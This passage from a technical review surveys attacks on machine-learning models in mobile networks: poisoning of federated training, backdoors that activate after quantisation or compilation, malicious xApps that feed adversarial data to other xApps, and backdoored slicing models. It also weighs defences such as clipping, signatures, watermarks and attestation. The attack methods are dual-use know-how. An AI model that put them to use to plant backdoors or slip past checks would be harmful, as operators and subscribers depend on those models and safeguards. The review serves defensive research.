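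Hardware differences also affect training, mostly through speed and availability. Phones vary in processor, memory, battery and connection, and a slow phone may send its update late or not at all. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a phone's capabilities often reflect its owner's income, so dropping slow phones biases the model. A service-quality model trained without them might work worst for people with old phones.

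Dropouts can also strengthen an attacker, who can keep its own phones plugged in. If 10 of 100 phones are malicious and 40 honest ones drop out because their batteries run low, the attacker's share of the round rises from 10% to about 17%.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) lists the extra communication and computation that defences such as encryption and auditing require, and recommends that experimenters report latency, memory and energy alongside accuracy. An edge server could probably handle the extra load, but a cheap sensor might not.

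### Experiments with network data

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to AIMLFW's traffic forecaster. It used records of internet traffic in Milan, and each of 100 base stations trained on its own history. The attacker added fake base stations that had access only to the starting model and the current one. Each fake station sent a model that pulled the shared model away from what it had learned.

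| Share of fake stations | Average error with the median rule |
|---|---|
| None | 0.211 |
| 5% | 0.229 |
| 10% | 0.258 |
| 20% | Over 100 |

The attack barely affected the model at 10% but made it useless at 20%. At 20%, it also defeated plain averaging, Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust. Older attacks had almost no effect on the median rule at 20%.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which discards extreme values for each weight, limited the error under their attack to 72.4, still more than 300 times the normal error. This figure is doubtful, because they also report an average squared error of 27.5 for the same test. An average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average error, which here would be over 5,000.

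It seems unlikely that 20% of the base stations in an operator's training system would be fake. Zhang and colleagues argue that open-source software makes a fake station cheap to build, but a station that can fool a phone still can't join the operator's training unless the server accepts its credentials. The results with 5% and 10% fake stations are probably more relevant to an operator that checks which stations take part.

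Other experiments trained models to detect attacks on the network. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) divided traffic from a private 5G testbed unevenly among ten simulated participants, seven of them malicious. Its method lowers the influence of participants whose updates looked unusual in past rounds.

| Rule | Accuracy with seven of ten participants malicious |
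|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 22.9% |
| Krum | 23.7% |
| Plain average | 47.3% |
| Median | 71.2% |
| FLTrust | 74.0% |
| Bulyan | 96.2% |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | 98.7% |

The comparison includes no run without an attack, so the drop in accuracy caused by the attacks is unknown. The method's success is also surprising, because it measures each update's distance from a kind of median and seven of the ten updates were malicious. The attackers used several techniques, including flipped labels and random noise, so their updates may not have formed a single cluster. Seven attackers who all sent the same false update would probably have been more effective.

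The method also depends on well-chosen thresholds, and accuracy fell as low as 55.4% with looser ones. Sheikhi and colleagues call all their improvements statistically significant, but six of the nine comparisons in their table are not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which rule an operator should choose.

*BRFID* (2026) reports an attack that did much less damage. Three participants each trained 100 decision trees to detect intrusions, with different types of attack in each participant's data, and the combined model took a majority vote. One participant flipped its labels, but accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96% because the other participants' 200 trees outvoted its 100. Voting also blocks model replacement, since a participant can't multiply a tree's vote by 100. But if two of the three participants had been dishonest,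 their trees would have won every vote.

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) reports on a model trained at the mobile edge to recognise floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 75% in the first round and 92% by the fifth. Poisoning cut the first-round figure to 15%. The defence keeps changing which devices take part and uses traffic analysis to avoid suspicious ones, which raised accuracy to as much as 88%. Leaving out two devices at random raised it to 57% at most.

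*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) describes vehicles that train without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours. When some vehicles trained on flipped labels, the errors spread over several hops to vehicles that had never met a poisoned one. The experimenters poisoned the vehicles with the most accurate models, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

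*Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN* (2026) reports 94.89% accuracy with plain averaging but leaves poisoning by dishonest participants to future work. The model scores 81.09% on a measure that counts every type of traffic equally, so it does worse on some types even when all participants are honest.

Tests on general datasets suggest that attacks still get past most filters. *XFED* (2026) tested attackers who didn't communicate with one another and made up 1% to 30% of participants. The attack got past every defence tested except FLTrust. But FLTrust failed in the Milan experiment, so an operator can't assume that a defence that protects a classifier will also protect a forecaster.

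### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers assume far too many attackers. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of participants would control 250 million phones. The team repeated the attacks with a much smaller share of participants under the attacker's control and with plain averaging.

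| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of participants | False updates from 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With simple defences such as clipping, accuracy mostly fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of participants were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that sophisticated aggregation rules are largely unnecessary in practice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) agrees that small shares of malicious participants are more realistic, because breaking into many devices is expensive.

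This is a good argument for phones, but it has limits. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, and without clipping, that share still lowered the accuracy of two of the models by about ten points. The experiments also covered only attacks that lower general accuracy, so they did not test backdoors, which leave general accuracy intact. *CARVY-FL* (2026) still treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat.

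If an operator has 10 million phones, 1,000 of them compromised, and picks 1,000 at random for each round, a compromised phone will take part on average once every ten rounds. Without clipping, a single update from that phone could replace the model. If updates are clipped and weighted equally, each one can move the model by at most a thousandth of the clipping limit. Clipping therefore seems worth adding to any system that trains on phones, whatever else the operator does.

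Shejwalkar and colleagues consider poisoning unlikely when there are at most about a hundred participants, all bound by contract and professionally maintained. An operator's own base stations fit this description well, but they often run the same software. If one vendor supplies 40% of the base stations, an attacker who corrupts that vendor's training package gains control of 40% of the participants with one update. Corrupting a library that all the stations use could raise this to 100%, and no rule that relies on an honest majority would help. Almost all the experiments assume that an attacker has to compromise devices one at a time, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

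Simulation also leaves out most of the work of an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained all their participants one after another on a single server with four GPUs, so they did not have to break into a phone, keep control of it or avoid the app store's checks. Simulated attackers usually stay in place for the whole run, whereas a real security update could remove many of them overnight and leave others on phones that no longer get updates. These omissions mostly make attacks look easier than they are. But simulated phones also rarely run out of battery or lose their connection, which can make a defence look better than it would in use.

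### Backdoors that appear after conversion

Developers often have to convert a trained model before it can run on a phone or an accelerator. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits, typically eight instead of 32, to save memory and power. A compiler then translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or reorder calculations to speed them up. Both steps slightly change the model's outputs, and an attacker can anticipate and exploit those changes.

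Suppose a unit in the model switches on a backdoor when the sum of ten weights exceeds 2.8. The attacker sets each weight to 0.26, so the sum is 2.6 and the backdoor stays off even when the trigger is present. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, which raises the sum to 3.0 and allows the backdoor to work. Tests on the original file would therefore have missed it.

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues showed that converting a model with TensorFlow's standard tool for phones can activate a hidden backdoor. The trigger had no effect on their image classifiers in 32-bit form but worked almost every time after conversion to eight bits. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues showed that a group of dishonest participants could plant such a backdoor through federated learning. Of the remedies the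 researchers tried, only retraining removed it consistently.

Compilers allow similar attacks. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues used a tampered compiler to add a backdoor that leaves no trace in the training data or the original weights. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues built models whose triggers did nothing until the models were compiled with an unmodified commercial compiler, after which they worked every time. They also examined 100 popular public models that nobody had attacked and found inputs that acted as triggers after compilation in 31 of them.

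These experiments used image and language models, so the risk to network models is inferred. AIMLFW's sample forecaster runs in TensorFlow on an ordinary server and skips these conversions. The phone's half of a channel-feedback model is a more likely target, because it has to run quickly on a small chip. An operator can reduce the risk by testing the converted file on the type of chip that will run it, and by signing that file. A signature on the original file doesn't cover changes made during conversion, and ordinary tests could still miss a trigger that nobody knows to look for.

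### Checking a model by training it again

An operator that suspects tampering can retrain the model from trusted data and code and compare the two versions. They will often differ even without tampering, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders.

The 16-bit format used by many models can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But a chip that adds the two 1s first gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order depends on the chip, the library version and sometimes the timing of the run. Training repeats such sums millions of times, and each small difference feeds into the next step.

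A checker therefore has to allow some difference between its results and the trainer's. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, the trainer saves the model at regular intervals so that a checker can repeat selected stretches of the training and accept results that are close enough. Researchers, some from the same group, later found ways to forge such records within the permitted margin.

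Exact repetition is possible with more effort. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the results and recorded the borderline rounding decisions for the checker. They got identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier and a small language model. They didn't test a model for communication networks, but a small traffic forecaster should be easier to repeat exactly, because an operator can train it twice on the same kind of processor with the same software versions.

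Federated training is much harder to repeat, because the data stays on the phones. The server could save every update and redo the averaging, which would expose a dishonest server but not a dishonest phone. With secure aggregation, the server couldn't do this, because it can't read the individual updates.

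## Testbed experiments on corrupted models in radio networks

Most tests of poisoned training measure only the model's accuracy. Subscribers notice a bad model only when the network acts on its outputs, and a few teams have tested this step on small radio networks and emulators. They attacked xApps and rApps that detect interference, save power or divide radio capacity between groups of users.

### What the attacker can reach

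The experiments differ most in the access they give the attacker. The xApps on a near-real-time RIC share a database of base station measurements, and in several tests a malicious xApp can write to it. The victim's model is unchanged but receives false measurements. Other tests let the attacker change the training data or supply the finished model. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) distinguishes poisoned data from tampered model files and concentrates on data, because O-RAN networks process so much of it that attackers have many chances to insert false records.

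| Access | What the attacker can change | Infrastructure flaw that could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a RIC's shared database | Measurements that a sound model is about to read | A malicious xApp, a container escape on the RIC's server, overly generous permissions |
| Writing to the training data | What the model learns | A leaked InfluxDB token, a compromised training cluster |
| Supplying the trained model | Everything the model does | A swapped Model.zip, a tampered notebook, a supplier's compromised release pipeline |
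| Sending radio signals | What phones and base stations receive | None needed |

Radio attacks reveal little about the training pipeline because they don't require a flaw in a library or platform. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such attacks. In one, weak but carefully shaped signals made models misclassify what they received. In the other, a company with legitimate access to the RIC's analytics passed them to a jammer, which used much less energy than a constantly transmitting jammer but did about as much damage.

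The database experiments assume that the attacker already has write access, and some separate evidence suggests that an attacker could get it. Gajjar and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that found hard-coded passwords and insecure default settings in the O-RAN Software Community's RIC software. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration that the RIC component managing connections to base stations used unencrypted HTTP, so a malicious xApp could intercept its messages. O-RAN has since required encryption on links to and from the RICs. Encryption wouldn't stop an xApp with permission to write to the database, but limiting that xApp to read access would.

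A malicious xApp that can send commands to base stations could do harm directly, without misleading another xApp's model. Misleading another xApp makes more sense for an attacker who can write data but can't control the network. It might also help the attacker avoid detection, because engineers might blame the xApp that gave the bad command and leave the malicious one running.

### One xApp that misleads another

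Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tested this on a small over-the-air network with one base station, one computer acting as a phone, a jammer and a near-real-time RIC. They cite only one earlier attack on an xApp, which used a simulated network.

An xApp in the test checked for jamming. When it detected jamming, the base station switched to adaptive modulation, which sends less data in each signal when reception is poor so that fewer blocks arrive damaged. Otherwise, the base station used a fast, fixed modulation setting. The team built two versions of the xApp's detection model. One had about 164,000 weights and used spectrograms, which are images of the radio signal, each covering 10 milliseconds. The other had 6,546 weights and used signal quality, data rate, error rate and modulation setting.

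The malicious xApp ran on the same RIC and had complete information about the victim's model. For each input value, it calculated whether a rise or a fall would push the model towards "no interference", and moved the value in that direction by a small amount, ε. Suppose a model's score for interference is 3a − 2b, and ε is 0.1. Lowering a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.1 cuts the score by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A spectrogram in this test had 128 × 128 = 16,384 values, so many small changes to them could add up to a large change in the score.

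With ε at 0.1, the spectrogram model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0%, and the other model's fell from 97.9% to 3.7%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, whereas the attack reversed nearly every answer. A person could see the changes to a spectrogram even at an ε of 0.03, but the control loop runs too fast for anyone to inspect the spectrograms.

The loop took 545.7 milliseconds with spectrograms and 55.8 with the four measurements, both within the near-real-time RIC's limit of one second. The attacker had to change each new record after it reached the database and before the victim read it. A more thorough attack, which adjusted the data in five steps, did slightly less damage to the network. Chiejina and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the extra time the attack needed.

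To measure the effect on the network, the researchers sent data from the phone for 90 seconds without jamming and 90 seconds with it. Under attack, throughput fell and more blocks arrived damaged. They show the results as curves and don't give an average loss.

The false data stopped the network from responding to a jammer but didn't itself damage the signal, so a real attacker would need a transmitter near the cell as well as a malicious xApp. The test jammer was deliberately strong, and the team left weaker interference to future work.

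Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), some of them Intel engineers, report attacks on a different kind of xApp, closer to traffic steering, that chooses the cell each phone connects to. When it worked properly, the xApp raised data rates for the worst-served phones by 54% on average, and an attacker who misled it could reduce that gain.

### Attacking a model without knowing it

Real attackers would rarely know a supplier's model in full. Gajjar and colleagues, who included one of the 2024 team, designed an attack that did not need this knowledge. Their malicious xApp read the victim model's inputs and outputs from the database and used them to train a copy. After 3,000 spectrograms, the best copy matched the victim's outputs 99.6% of the time. The attacker could then use the copy to find harmful changes and apply them to the victim's data.

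Time was a bigger obstacle. The attacker needed 4 seconds to calculate a change for each spectrogram with the best copy, a large network called DenseNet, and 1.4 seconds with a smaller one called MobileNet. The attacker missed 87.5% of spectrograms with DenseNet and 64.5% with MobileNet. These figures are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving about every half second, since an attacker who needs 4 seconds for each could then alter only one in eight.

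They avoided this problem with a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that the attacker calculates in advance and adds to every input. It takes almost no time to apply but is less precise.

| Design of the attacker's copy | Agreement with the victim | Victim's accuracy, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the victim | 98.9% | 90.2% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
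| DenseNet | 99.6% | 98.8% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 96.9% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |

Gajjar and colleagues say their attack is comparable to one with full knowledge of the model. The table supports this only for large changes to the input. The pattern from DenseNet had almost no effect at an ε of 0.1, which reduced accuracy to zero in the 2024 test. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker without inside knowledge seems to need much larger changes. If the values in a spectrogram run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 allows each value to change by up to half the range.

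A close copy also doesn't guarantee a good attack. The ResNet copy's outputs matched the victim model's 98.8% of the time, but it produced the weakest pattern at an ε of 0.5, so an attacker would have trouble knowing in advance which copy to use.

For the network test, the team chose MobileNet because DenseNet was too slow, which is a slightly odd reason because a pattern calculated in advance doesn't slow down the attack. With the MobileNet pattern, the xApp failed to detect interference correctly, the base station kept its fixed setting, and throughput fell while errors rose. Changes calculated separately for each spectrogram had a less consistent effect because many arrived too late. These results also appear only as curves.

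### Switching off cells at the busiest time

The same study includes an attack on an rApp that saves power. In the emulated network, three coverage cells each reach about 2 kilometres, and each overlaps with two smaller capacity cells that provide extra speed. The rApp reads how much of each cell's radio capacity is in use, then decides which capacity cells to switch on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained the rApp's model on 40 days of readings taken every 15 minutes from a real city network.

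The attacker again trained a copy of the victim's model and used it to calculate a universal pattern, this time to cause a chosen decision, such as switching off both capacity cells. At an ε of 0.5, the best pattern calculated without access to the victim's model caused the chosen decision 68.8% of the time and some wrong decision 90.0% of the time. At an ε of 0.1, a pattern from the same copy did so 14.6% and 25.2% of the time, respectively.

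An rApp also gives the attacker much more time. A slower method, which calculated separate changes for each input, took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. With a reading every 15 minutes, the attacker could prepare about 250 inputs between readings. That is enough for a small area, but attacking thousands of cells would require more computers or a universal pattern.

In the emulator, the attack switched off two of the six capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which became overloaded. Phones still had service because the coverage cell stayed on, but throughput dropped sharply. Gajjar and colleagues report no power figures. Switching cells off would presumably have saved energy, and the opposite attack, which keeps idle cells running, would waste it.

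This attack needs write access to the load readings. A malicious rApp that prepares data for other rApps would have it, and so would anyone who could log in to the database with a default password. The administrator's token in AIMLFW's guide would give similar access to the measurements stored in AIMLFW.

### Backdoors from poisoned training

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks* and the 2024 study left the victim's model as its supplier built it. A flaw in the training pipeline could let an attacker change what the model learns. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the data that O-RAN applications use and how attackers could corrupt it. For backdoors in xApps, it cites *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025), which followed a poisoned model from training to a running network.

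The xApp divides radio capacity between slices, which are virtual networks that share the same base stations. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward. The attacker changes some of the recorded measurements and rewards, so the model learns that the attacker's chosen action earns the highest reward whenever the trigger appears.

The trigger is a pattern in the measurements that the base station sends to the RIC over the E2 interface. Lacava and colleagues made it harder to notice by combining several kinds of measurement. With the better of two poisoning methods, the model took the attacker's chosen action about 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. An attacker could use this to favour one service provider's customers over a competitor's.

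The team then ran the poisoned xApps on a standard near-real-time RIC in Colosseum, a large network emulator with real radio hardware. Average user throughput fell by 87%. This is the best evidence so far that corrupted training data can seriously damage mobile service.

This attack requires poisoning the training data and later tampering with the E2 messages to set off the backdoor. A leaked database token might be enough for the poisoning but wouldn't give access to E2. The attacker could do without that access by choosing a trigger that ordinary phones can produce, such as a sudden run of poor signal readings. But poor reception might then set off the backdoor by accident and alert the operator.

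In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier that sells a finished xApp containing a backdoor. Their paper is mainly about a defence, but they first planted backdoors using four methods. The model reads eight measurements over 20 time steps and chooses between a normal action and a harmful one. The trigger makes the readings look worse, with lower data rates, more errors and slower modulation.

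The xApp's score, which adds up its rewards over 50 steps, fell from about 0.17 to about −4.7 under most of the attacks. This says little about lost service, because the researchers set a fixed penalty for each harmful action. The largest they tried was 0.12, and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before:

0.12 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.12 × 39.5 ≈ 4.7

With no penalty, the score dropped only to −0.16, so the penalty accounts for nearly the whole fall. Uddin and colleagues used recorded data, in which a bad decision can't change what a phone receives, and plan to test a live RIC later. Their results are good evidence that a trigger can control an xApp's decisions, but the evidence of damage to service comes from the Colosseum test.

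### From a wrong forecast to lost service

None of these attacks used AIMLFW's traffic forecaster, which someone with the database token could train to underpredict traffic in a busy cell.

Dayaratne and colleagues describe a traffic-steering system in which this could matter. One xApp stores measurements in the shared database. Another predicts the speed each phone would get in its own cell and in neighbouring ones. A third uses these predictions to decide which phones to move, and a fourth sends the commands to the base stations. If the predicted speeds for a busy cell were too high, the system could send more phones there and worsen the congestion. The paper analyses the system but reports no experiment.

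| Step | Interference xApp | Power-saving rApp | Slicing xApp | AIMLFW's traffic forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw gives the attacker access | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Untested |
| The model gives a wrong answer | Accuracy falls from 98% to 0% | Wrong decision 90% of the time | Attacker's choice about 90% of the time | Untested |
| The network takes a wrong action | Keeps a fixed modulation setting | Switches off two of six capacity cells | Divides capacity unfairly | Untested |
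| Service gets worse | Lower throughput, more errors | Lower throughput | 87% lower throughput | Untested |

The figures in a column can come from separate runs. For example, the 90% for the power-saving rApp comes from tests on the city data, while the two cells shut down in the emulator. Multiplying these figures would give a meaningless probability.

There is indirect evidence for parts of the forecaster's chain. In the Milan experiment, fake base stations made a traffic forecaster less accurate, though by sending false model updates. The power-saving test recorded what happens when too many phones end up in one cell. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an attack that exploits a traffic-steering xApp in a network whose participants don't all trust one another. The step from forecast to command is probably the weakest link, because it depends on how much weight the xApp gives to a single prediction.

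The interference and power-saving tests measured throughput and errors, but not dropped calls, failed emergency calls or the time an operator would take to repair the damage. An 87% loss of throughput would not necessarily cut off service. It would make video calls difficult for many users, but a text message might still get through.

### What could limit the damage

A base station doesn't have to carry out every command from an xApp. In the interference test, the safe choice was adaptive modulation, which base stations commonly use without an xApp. A rule that restored adaptive modulation whenever errors passed a certain level would probably have prevented much of the damage. The experimenters tested the model without such a rule, so their results are for a network where the xApp had unusually free control of modulation.

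For the power-saving rApp, the operator could forbid switching off any cell that is more than, say, 30% full. This works only if the base station checks its own traffic counter. If the rule is checked against the same database the rApp uses, the attacker's false readings will satisfy the rule too.

Guaranteeing each slice a minimum share of capacity could limit an attack on slices. Suppose three slices share a base station and the operator guarantees each at least 20% of the station's capacity. An attacker who fully controlled the xApp could then give one slice no more than 60%. The other two would suffer at busy times but would keep some service. The guarantees waste capacity when a slice is idle, unless the base station can lend that capacity to other slices and take it back quickly.

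Other applications might notice the problem, but they might also be affected by it. In the traffic-steering system that Dayaratne and colleagues describe, an xApp for detecting unusual behaviour reads the same database as the other xApps. An attacker who can write to that database could deceive both the detector and the xApps it is meant to protect. A detector that gets its measurements by a separate route would be more useful.

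Mayhoub and colleagues recommend considering human supervision for high-impact actions, along with monitoring after each action. Some of the newer systems they survey use language models to manage the network and already ask a person to approve changes. An rApp often works over minutes or hours, so an engineer could plausibly review a plan to switch off cells. xApps act too fast for human review, so it would be more practical to limit how many phones they can move in a minute and to undo a change automatically if service gets worse.

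An operator could also compare each forecast with last week's traffic at the same hour and ignore the model when the two differ greatly. This would catch crude attacks, but it would also reject correct forecasts of traffic surges during football matches and concerts, when operators most need forecasts.

### How well small testbeds represent live networks

The interference tests used a single phone on a channel 5 megahertz wide, with a simplified version of the E2 interface. The power-saving test had nine emulated cells. A commercial network has thousands of cells with many phones in each, and its vendors and operators may have built in limits that a research prototype lacks. These differences probably make it harder for one bad model output to degrade service in a commercial network than in the tests.

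Copying a model may also be harder outside the laboratory. The attacker's copy was trained on data from the same testbed as the victim's model, with the same radios and type of jamming. Real cells differ in their buildings, antennas and users, so a pattern that fools the model in one cell may fail in another.

But a live network could make an attack worse. An operator may run one model across a whole region, so a poisoned file could cause the same mistake in hundreds of cells at once. If the power-saving rApp switched off capacity cells across a city, phones would have fewer lightly loaded neighbouring cells to move to. None of the experiments covered an area large enough to measure this.

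Better evidence will be hard to get. Lacava and colleagues point out that researchers can't test attacks on a production network because any loss of performance would affect subscribers. Mayhoub and colleagues note that no large public O-RAN datasets exist, and that operators try only a narrow range of settings in live networks to avoid poor service. A model trained on operators' records may therefore behave unpredictably when false data takes it outside that range.

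Operators could do part of this testing themselves without risk to subscribers. They could disconnect the output of a copy of a working model from the network, feed the copy false readings, and count how many harmful commands it would have sent and how many of those their existing limits would have blocked. They would still need an emulator or an isolated group of test cells to find out how phones would respond to the rest.

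## Tests of the defences

Limits on what an xApp may do reduce the damage after a model goes wrong. Other defences aim to keep a bad model out of the network, protect a good one while it runs, or catch one that misbehaves. Researchers have tested these other defences much less than they have tested attacks, and some that WG11 makes mandatory appear to have no published test on a network model.

### What a signature covers

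To sign a model file, a supplier first runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. The supplier then signs the number with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file they received. If the check passes, the file is identical to the one signed with the private key.

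Suppose a supplier starts training the service-quality model at 2 a.m. and signs Model.zip at 3 a.m. The operator checks the file and loads it at 4 a.m.

| Time | What the attacker does | Signature check at 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Writes low byte counts for a busy cell into the training database | Passes |
| 1:30 | Adds a backdoor to the training notebook | Passes |
| 3:30 | Swaps Model.zip in the store | Fails |
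| 5:00 | Flips a bit in the running copy | Passed an hour ago |

The signature check doesn't detect the first two attacks because they happen before signing. It takes little computation and stops the swap completely, provided the attacker doesn't have the key.

In *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark instead of a signature and got much the same result. A watermark is a secret input that produces a chosen output only in the authorised model. Their model identified ten radio devices by the small differences that each device's hardware causes in its signal. To create the watermark, they blended several devices' signals and trained the model to label the blend as an eleventh device. The model did so 99.95% of the time and still classified 98.82% of ordinary signals correctly.

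They then built a model with both the watermark and a backdoor. It passed the watermark check, and the backdoor still worked. The check correctly identified where the model came from but could not show whether it was safe.

When Chen and colleagues retrained the watermarked model for other devices, the watermark still worked every time. This helps an operator trace a stolen model, but it also means that a watermark, unlike a signature, can't show that nobody has changed the weights.

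### Build records and the assurance rubric

A build record, or provenance record, is a signed statement of which source code went into a program and which system built it. A model's record could also include hashes of the notebook and the training data. An operator that later found a backdoor in the notebook could use these records to find every model trained with it. The records wouldn't reveal false byte counts in the training data, because the hash of a poisoned dataset looks like any other hash.

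Chiu (2026), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications*, combines build records, SBOMs and evidence of careful development in a rubric that gives each xApp or rApp a level from 0 to 3.

| Level | Development | SBOM | Build and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informal review | None required | Unsigned, or impossible to verify |
| 1 | Written policy, basic review | SBOM and a basic scan | Signed, with version labels that can't change |
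| 2 | Protected build and release systems | Adds a list of approved components, and monitoring | Controlled build with a verifiable record |
| 3 | Separate people for separate duties, hardened build machines | Adds a record of which known flaws matter | Hardened build platform, protection against a return to old versions |

An application's level is the lowest of its three scores. An rApp that scores 3 for development, 3 for its SBOM and 1 for its build record is therefore a level 1 application. The operator sets a minimum level for each part of the network, and a checking program accepts the application, blocks it or passes it to a person.

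Chiu analyses three attacks in theory and leaves measurement for later. The rubric's error rate is therefore unknown, and nobody has timed the checks or tested whether two reviewers would give the same application the same level.

Chiu suggests level 1 as the minimum defence against a malicious package with the same name as a company's internal one. The fake torchtriton package, a real attack of this kind, suggests that level 1 might not be enough. A basic scan looks for components with known flaws, and a newly uploaded package has no known flaws. Its name in the SBOM would also look right. An operator would need the approved list at level 2, which would have to specify each package's source as well as its name.

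Another example is a tampered update, which Chiu expects an operator to block at level 2 because the signature or build record won't match. That should work if the attacker replaces the file after the build. In the LiteLLM attack of October 2026, however, the project's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version, so the build record might well have matched too. The record would still help investigators afterwards, which seems reason enough to use the rubric, but the rubric doesn't test whether the software is malicious.

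### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Signatures protect a file until somebody loads it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data and the running program after that, even from the owner of the server. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents other software on the server from reading it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

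NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It works only with a suitable CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel CPUs with TDX and AMD CPUs with SEV.

Before sending any data, the operator needs evidence that the protection is really on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how an H100 provides it, partly from patents and partly by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver. In outline:

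1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only one small processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and refuses to run anything else. This is secure boot.
3. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The GPU produces a report of its firmware and settings, with a signature that the operator can trace back to the key in the chip.
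5. The operator checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the report with the expected values. The processor produces a similar report for the virtual machine.

The last two steps are attestation. If both reports are correct, the operator can release the training data to the machine. An intruder who takes over the host, for example by escaping from a container, should see only encrypted memory.

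Attestation identifies the software but doesn't check whether it is safe. If an engineer loads a tampered notebook into an approved virtual machine, the attestation report still matches the expected values unless the operator has arranged for the notebook to be measured too. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of large generative models, using TDX and an H100. A similar method might one day let an operator verify that a supplier trained a forecaster on a particular dataset, though not that the dataset was trustworthy.

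The host can also switch the machine off at any time. Gu and colleagues note that neither the CPU nor the GPU protection covers availability. Some information still leaks. According to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the H100's driver encrypts the contents of its control messages but not the data describing the message queue.

### What it costs to train this way

On Hopper GPUs, the virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in ordinary memory, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Training therefore slows down mainly when a lot of data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Newer GPUs can encrypt the connection directly, which avoids the extra copying, but the CPU has to support this too.

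Encryption should add little time to training the AIMLFW forecaster. Two four-byte numbers every ten milliseconds come to about 69 megabytes a day for one cell. If the server encrypts a gigabyte per second, a hundred passes over that data would add about seven seconds. Encryption could add much more time to training a large model on several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange results after every step.

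This is an estimate, and nobody seems to have measured the overhead for a network model. Gu and colleagues cite several projects to speed up NVIDIA's system, which suggests the slowdown is noticeable for some jobs. An operator could measure the overhead by timing one training run with the protection on and another with it off.

### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

In 2025 two teams published three attacks on these protections, each using a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between a server's memory module and its slot. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older DDR4 memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. The Battering RAM team used this to get a backdoored virtual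 machine attested as genuine.

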